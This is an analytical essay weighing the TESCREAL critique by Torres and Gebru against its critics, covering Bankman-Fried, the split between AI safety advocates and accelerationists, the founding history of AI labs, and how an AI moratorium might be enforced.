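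Hughes and Sennesh have a better objection, that the critics ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. They share some of the criticisms of the ideologies and of the elites, and want the left to develop its own futurism. Another forum member cited Iain M. Banks, a socialist novelist whose Culture books depict a society run by benevolent AIs, where people routinely modify their genes and change gender. The same member noted that many leftists supported eugenics in the 1930s. Both examples suggest that we can infer little about someone's politics from their interest in improving human beings.

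Torres has increasingly used personal experience as evidence. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres tells journalists about being an active member of "the TESCREAL movement" from 2009 to 2019, meeting many of its leading figures, and being friends with Daniel Kokotajlo, now a prominent AI forecaster, when he was a graduate student. Torres also cites a 2023 survey ranking Torres the sixth most prolific writer on existential risk.

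This is good evidence of what the people Torres knew believed up to 2019, but weaker evidence about people who have joined since or donors Torres never met. Personal ties show only that ideas could have passed between people. We can't infer what Torres or Kokotajlo thinks now from the fact that they were friends. If associating with members of these movements were enough to discredit someone, it would discredit Torres, who spent ten years among them.

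### A genealogy of the critics

In a post on the forum, one effective altruist applied the genealogical method to Torres and Gebru, tracing their rhetoric to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism in the early modern period. According to the post, romantic reactionaries took up these ideas in the nineteenth century, followed by literary movements hostile to modernity. The writer claims that the ideas then moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and 1968, and reached their present form in the environmental and anti-globalisation activism of the 1990s. The post gives this lineage an acronym of more than twenty terms, and the first commenter asked whether it was satire.

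The writer was serious, but claimed only that Torres and Gebru drew on earlier thinkers with religious assumptions, not that they were secretly religious themselves. Commenters were interested but sceptical. One asked how anybody could check the historical claims. Another objected that Torres and Gebru accuse a particular group of using fantasies about progress for its own ends, and don't oppose progress as such. This commenter also found it hard to believe that secular intellectuals were covertly taking sides in an old theological dispute.

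Some Christian writers have taken up the label. Dürr's *Transhumanism*, a theologian's contribution to a series on TESCREAL, traces transhumanism to eugenics much as Torres does. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Sammons (2026) says the movement amounts to a new religion and an imitation of Catholicism. This agreement doesn't discredit Torres, since a Catholic may agree with Torres for reasons Torres rejects. Even if the forum writer's history were entirely correct, Torres and Gebru could still be right about AI companies. Effective altruists can use the same defence against the eugenics lineage, but to be consistent they must also accept it when it protects Torres and Gebru.

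### From thought experiments to conduct

Torres also argues about what these movements' beliefs might lead their members to do, and that argument doesn't depend on ancestry or company. Some of the views Torres cites are alarming. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people. Yudkowsky has argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres asks what people would refuse to do if they believed the result would be paradise.

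Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments. To find where our intuitions and principles conflict, philosophers ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. Most don't live by their conclusions, as the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found when they studied how ethicists behave. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger." The defence therefore depends on which conclusions they act on.

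According to Brennan, people in these movements have seldom acted on their more alarming views. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has consistently told people not to take harmful jobs in order to donate their pay. When an argument favors doing terrible things for a minuscule chance of preventing extinction, philosophers in these movements mostly treat it as a paradox to solve. People who devote their careers to the risk from AI generally think the danger is large and near, so they don't need such arguments. Large funders spread their money between present and future people.

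The obvious counterexample is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make money to give away. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers and others of billions of dollars. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes people who do evil things. A forum member thought this reply dismissed the problem too easily, because Bankman-Fried had been a highly influential and respected figure in the movement, and doubted that he would have committed the fraud if effective altruism had never existed.

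Another member thought Bankman-Fried had committed fraud for the usual reasons, such as overconfidence and the lack of controls in the cryptocurrency business. Effective altruism might have exposed him to temptation, but his psychology seemed much like that of the fraudster Bernard Madoff. A third argued that if the fraud had come from a cold calculation about doing good, the calculation should at least have made sense. As this member remembered it, Bankman-Fried was making long-term investments in the last months that he couldn't easily sell, which made bankruptcy more likely and were a bad bet even for someone indifferent to risk.

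Bad execution doesn't rule out a bad principle, however, and Bankman-Fried had endorsed one in public. In a 2022 interview the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and asked whether he would keep playing. He was largely willing. After ten rounds the expected value is higher than at the start, but the world has almost certainly gone:

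expected value: (2 × 0.51)¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the original

chance that anything is left: 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840

Although this doesn't prove that he reasoned the same way about his customers' money, it shows that at least one powerful effective altruist took a repugnant conclusion seriously outside the classroom. One case can't refute Brennan's claim that this seldom happens, but the claim is not very reassuring when one person can do billions of dollars of damage.

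The member who raised Bankman-Fried's case was more worried about AI, because some people in the movement are trying to build what they believe will be a godlike machine, and any flaws in their values could become permanent. Another forum member said that pressing ahead may kill everyone now alive, while delaying may mean that a vast future population never exists. Anyone who accepts that description and builds advanced AI now has to decide in practice how much risk of death to impose on the public for the sake of people who don't yet exist.

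## Do safety advocates belong with those racing to build AGI?

Critics of the TESCREAL thesis object that its label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants a halt to advanced AI, and Andreessen, who condemns anyone who delays it. They say this hides the disagreement that matters most for policy, because a government can't follow both.

Safety advocates and accelerationists take their disagreement seriously. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The man charged with the attack had named Yudkowsky as an influence in a podcast interview, Religion News Service reports. Yudkowsky denounced the attack, saying that "only law can prevent extinction", and put some of the blame on accelerationists. Andreessen wrote that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson.

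The acronym is also an awkward guide to who is racing, because it includes two movements from which many opponents of the race have come and leaves out effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement most openly in favour of building AI as fast as possible. Supporters of e/acc meant it to counter and even mock effective altruism. Torres counts it as part of the bundle anyway, and at the 2023 Truthdig event Gebru suggested that they might have to add it to the acronym.

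### What safety advocates have asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. Yudkowsky didn't, because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium in *TIME* that same week.

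Two months later, more than 350 people, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Altman's and Hassabis's signatures are a problem for the broadest form of the objection. If believing and saying that AI could wipe out humanity is enough to make someone a safety advocate, then the heads of two of the leading companies in the race are safety advocates. The objection is much stronger when it concerns pause advocates, who want development halted.

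Pause advocates have since asked for more than a pause. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares's book called for an international ban, and the Future of Life Institute organised a statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Some dissent has come from inside the companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reported the departure of Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

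On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, that it uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and that it "is not a safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The Center's statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

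The signers included Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, and Guillaume Verdon, the best-known effective accelerationist, who posts as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026) picked out Verdon's name in *'Not a safe AI company'*. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed too, and people can object to one company's conduct without agreeing on whether anyone should build superintelligence. The shared signatures therefore don't establish the similarity that Torres might see between Soares and Verdon.

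The statement does not demand a halt, so it is weaker evidence than the pause letters of what safety advocates want. But it shows that they are willing to attack Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism. The complaint about safety branding closely resembles what Gebru and Torres wrote about AI companies in 2024.

### Do the two camps want the same future?

One of Torres's two answers to the objection is that the camps have the same aims. In the essay that opens with the imaginary party, Torres compares Yudkowsky with Verdon. Verdon wants to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He doesn't mind whether it shares our values, so long as it is conscious and spreads through space, and he has no problem with it replacing humanity. In Torres's account, Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence as soon as possible, but only after researchers have learned to align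 it with human values. It would then turn people into digital posthumans, who would also spread through space. The only significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky wants the superintelligence to have our values so that people like him survive. Torres considers the two worldviews otherwise "identical twins" and calls both "pro-extinctionist".

Yudkowsky's own writing supports part of this, because it shows that he hopes for a posthuman future. In 2000 he wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that "we should help make it happen". He has since become far more afraid of it, but in 2023 he was still writing about "reaching the stars someday".

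Torres describes the pause as temporary, which is less certain. Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite" moratorium in *TIME*, which doesn't mean a permanent one, and he would presumably end it if someone solved the alignment problem. If nobody ever did, his position would commit him to never building superintelligence, whereas Verdon's position doesn't require solving alignment first.

The one remaining difference is large. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay on LessWrong, that a future shaped by minds without human values would contain almost nothing worth having. He would therefore regard Verdon's success as a catastrophe even if conscious machines ended up surrounding every star.

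The label "pro-extinctionist" is harder to judge. Torres reports several remarks by Yudkowsky, including one that he isn't worried about posthumans replacing humans so long as they are "better". That sounds much like Verdon. But Yudkowsky's *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* argues that saving a life is good no matter how old the person is, and Brennan told Religion News Service that he is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

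Part of the disagreement is about personal identity, specifically whether you survive if a computer runs a copy of your mind with your memories and character. Brennan accepts that Torres may think you don't. On that view, Yudkowsky's paradise would contain no humans, whatever he intends. But Yudkowsky would then be mistaken about what survival requires, which is different from being content for everyone to die.

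This table adds Torres to the comparison:

| | Yudkowsky | Verdon | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies race to build superintelligence now? | No | Yes | No |
| Should posthumans eventually fill the universe? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would a superintelligence without human values be acceptable? | No | Yes, if conscious | No |

Torres's argument relies on the middle row. Torres and Yudkowsky agree on the top row, which is the one that would matter to anyone voting on a bill to halt AI development.

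Torres told Religion News Service that effective altruists and accelerationists differ on timing, but a policy dispute can be entirely about timing. Suppose two drug companies both hope to sell the same medicine, and one refuses to do so until trials have shown that it is safe. They have the same goal, but a regulator would treat them very differently, and if the trials failed, only one of them would be selling the drug.

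Torres has also relied on the difference. In a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres warned that people convinced of an AI apocalypse might turn to violence to prevent it, and quoted the minutes of a safety workshop at which someone had proposed "be Ted Kaczynski". Torres admits that it is unclear how serious the participants were. But the warning makes sense only if such people really want to stop AGI, and Torres can't treat their opposition as both sincere enough to be dangerous and a trivial variation on Verdon's view.

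A writer can use the TESCREAL label without hiding the conflict between doomers and accelerationists. Ethan Zuckerman, who shares Torres's and Gebru's low opinion of these ideologies, uses it in Prospect to explain that conflict to readers who might otherwise find it "esoteric, if not entirely insane".

### Did safety advocates start the race?

Torres's other answer is causal. Whatever safety advocates want now, their movements helped to create the companies that are racing. The account, which Torres and Gebru have told in several places, goes roughly like this:

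1. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit, a series of conferences, with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. It made the idea of superintelligence better known.
2. Through the Summit, DeepMind obtained its first funding from Thiel. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had earlier worked for the cosmist Ben Goertzel.
3. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, who had invested in it, began warning of disaster and helped to start OpenAI as a safer alternative. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start the company.
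4. Some of OpenAI's researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, decided that it wasn't careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was an early effective altruist, and its early backers had links to the movement.

The third step has the best evidence because Altman was describing a decision he took part in, though he may have enjoyed crediting the race to its most famous opponent. The second step is harder to assess. Thiel's money clearly helped DeepMind, but we don't know whether the founders would have found another investor. Google bought the company only four years after they started it, so other people could see its value, but by then it had results to show.

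Money from the movements also mattered more to Anthropic at the beginning than it does now. Gebru said in 2023 that the company had received hundreds of millions of dollars from "TESCREAL billionaires", most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from the stock market in November 2026. Even if effective altruists had invested $1 billion, the stock market raised over eighty times that, and probably few of the people buying shares were thinking about posthumans. The movements' ideas may explain why the founders started the company but not why investors keep funding it.

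Still, the history is substantially right, and it is embarrassing for safety advocates. Fear of a badly made AGI led people to found one company after another, and each new company gave the others a reason to hurry. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has made the same case against Anthropic's leading researchers, saying that they scaled up GPT quickly while at OpenAI and then started a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities. The writer thinks each step sped up AGI more than anything else they did could offset, but admits that the analysis isn't balanced.

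But people can help to start a race and later oppose it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed the American government to look into atomic weapons, and in 1945 he organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. A good history of the bomb would include him, but it would not list him among the bomb's supporters in the summer of 1945. Similarly, Yudkowsky's influence on Altman belongs in the history of OpenAI, but it does not make him a supporter of the race to build AGI.

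The causal argument works better against people who are still contributing. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, joined Anthropic in 2025. Brennan has friends who work there and care deeply about the world going well, and knows other people who think the company is part of the problem. Brennan has regularly been to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Both groups may call themselves safety advocates. Torres can reasonably count the people who are building AGI among those racing to build it, but this gives no reason to count the people who object to their work.

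### What the history leaves out

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service in May 2026 that the thesis was polemical and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. He said few scholars had engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the concept is relatively new and that people are increasingly using it. On the charge of being polemical, Torres thought there was good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous, powerful and "often racist".

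Lazar's and Torres's remarks about tone, and Torres's about popularity, have no bearing on whether the history is complete. Torres does take up that question in the essay for sceptics, challenging Lazar by name to explain the race exhaustively without mentioning all seven ideologies. Torres says it can't be done. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Lazar's complaint, which was that other things besides the ideologies also played a part. An exhaustive explanation would have to include them.

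Gebru herself has identified one of the missing strands. At the 2023 event, she described the present industry as a merger between people in the bundle and researchers in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on deep learning for decades and, she said, weren't in the bundle. Without their work, the people who wanted AGI would have had nothing to scale up.

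Torres has since written an entry of about 16,000 words on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*. The entry links the bundle to all the frontier AI companies. The invitation suggests that the editors think the subject is important, but it doesn't settle Lazar's objection, since Torres is one of the two people whose account Lazar disputes.

### Gebru's different answer

Torres has written nearly all the direct replies to critics, and also made the comparison between Yudkowsky and Verdon. Gebru objects to safety advocates mostly because of how their warnings affect public debate.

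Gebru set out her position within days of the pause letter. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that she wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and the four replied with a statement. *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, from Fox Business, quotes them agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated media, but objecting that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI are already here and come from the acts of people and companies. It calls on regulators to require transparency, hold companies accountable and prevent exploitative labour practices.

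AI has advanced so much since 2023 that "imagined" is no longer a fair word for systems that compete with people at intellectual work. But the argument about present harms doesn't depend on that word, because a company can train on artists' work without permission, or underpay the people who filter its chatbot's output, however capable its systems are.

At the Truthdig event four months later, Gebru called utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". In both stories, AI is almost all-powerful and a small group of clever people must save everyone else from its misuse. She thought this suited the companies, since customers will buy a product they believe is nearly superintelligent, and politicians worried about extinction won't ask about wages. Her main example was Musk, who she said predicts an apocalypse whenever he can't control the leading AI company. She claimed that he announced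 his own AI company the day after signing the pause letter. In fact, he announced xAI that July, but he had registered it in March, before the letter came out, which if anything supports her argument.

Musk called for a pause and went on racing, but he isn't typical of pause advocates, most of whom have no AI company to protect. Gebru's argument also doesn't require safety advocates and accelerationists to share an ideology. She could be right that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms even if everyone who engages in it is sincere and wants the race to end. She also acknowledged that Bengio, who had never belonged to the bundle, had come to fear extinction, so fearing extinction is not a reliable sign of the ideologies she and Torres describe.

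### Who would enforce a moratorium?

Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan points this out because Torres has attacked Yudkowsky for describing how a moratorium might work. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement under which countries would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Someone then asked him on social media how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population", with room to spare.

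Torres took 40,000 as the size of such a population, subtracted it from the roughly 8,054,000,000 people then alive, and concluded that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion die for the sake of reaching the stars. The subtraction is correct, but Torres's conclusion leaves out Yudkowsky's belief that AGI would kill everyone. He was comparing a world with some survivors to a world with none. Someone who thinks the danger from AGI is small has good reason to find his answer appalling, but that disagreement is about how likely AGI is to kill us, and it would remain even if nobody cared about reaching the stars.

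Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, as NATO countries did when they helped Ukraine. Brennan has "no idea" how Torres's moratorium would be enforced without the threat of military intervention, and accuses Torres of lacking intellectual honesty about the moratorium's downsides.

The accusation goes too far, because states enforce many agreements without air strikes. Governments could inspect data centres, restrict the sale of advanced chips and impose sanctions on countries that cheat, and Torres could support all this while rejecting air strikes. But a nuclear-armed country determined to build AGI might put up with sanctions. Other countries would then have to let it go ahead or threaten force, and Torres, who thinks even the best outcome of the race would eliminate our species, has to say which option to support.
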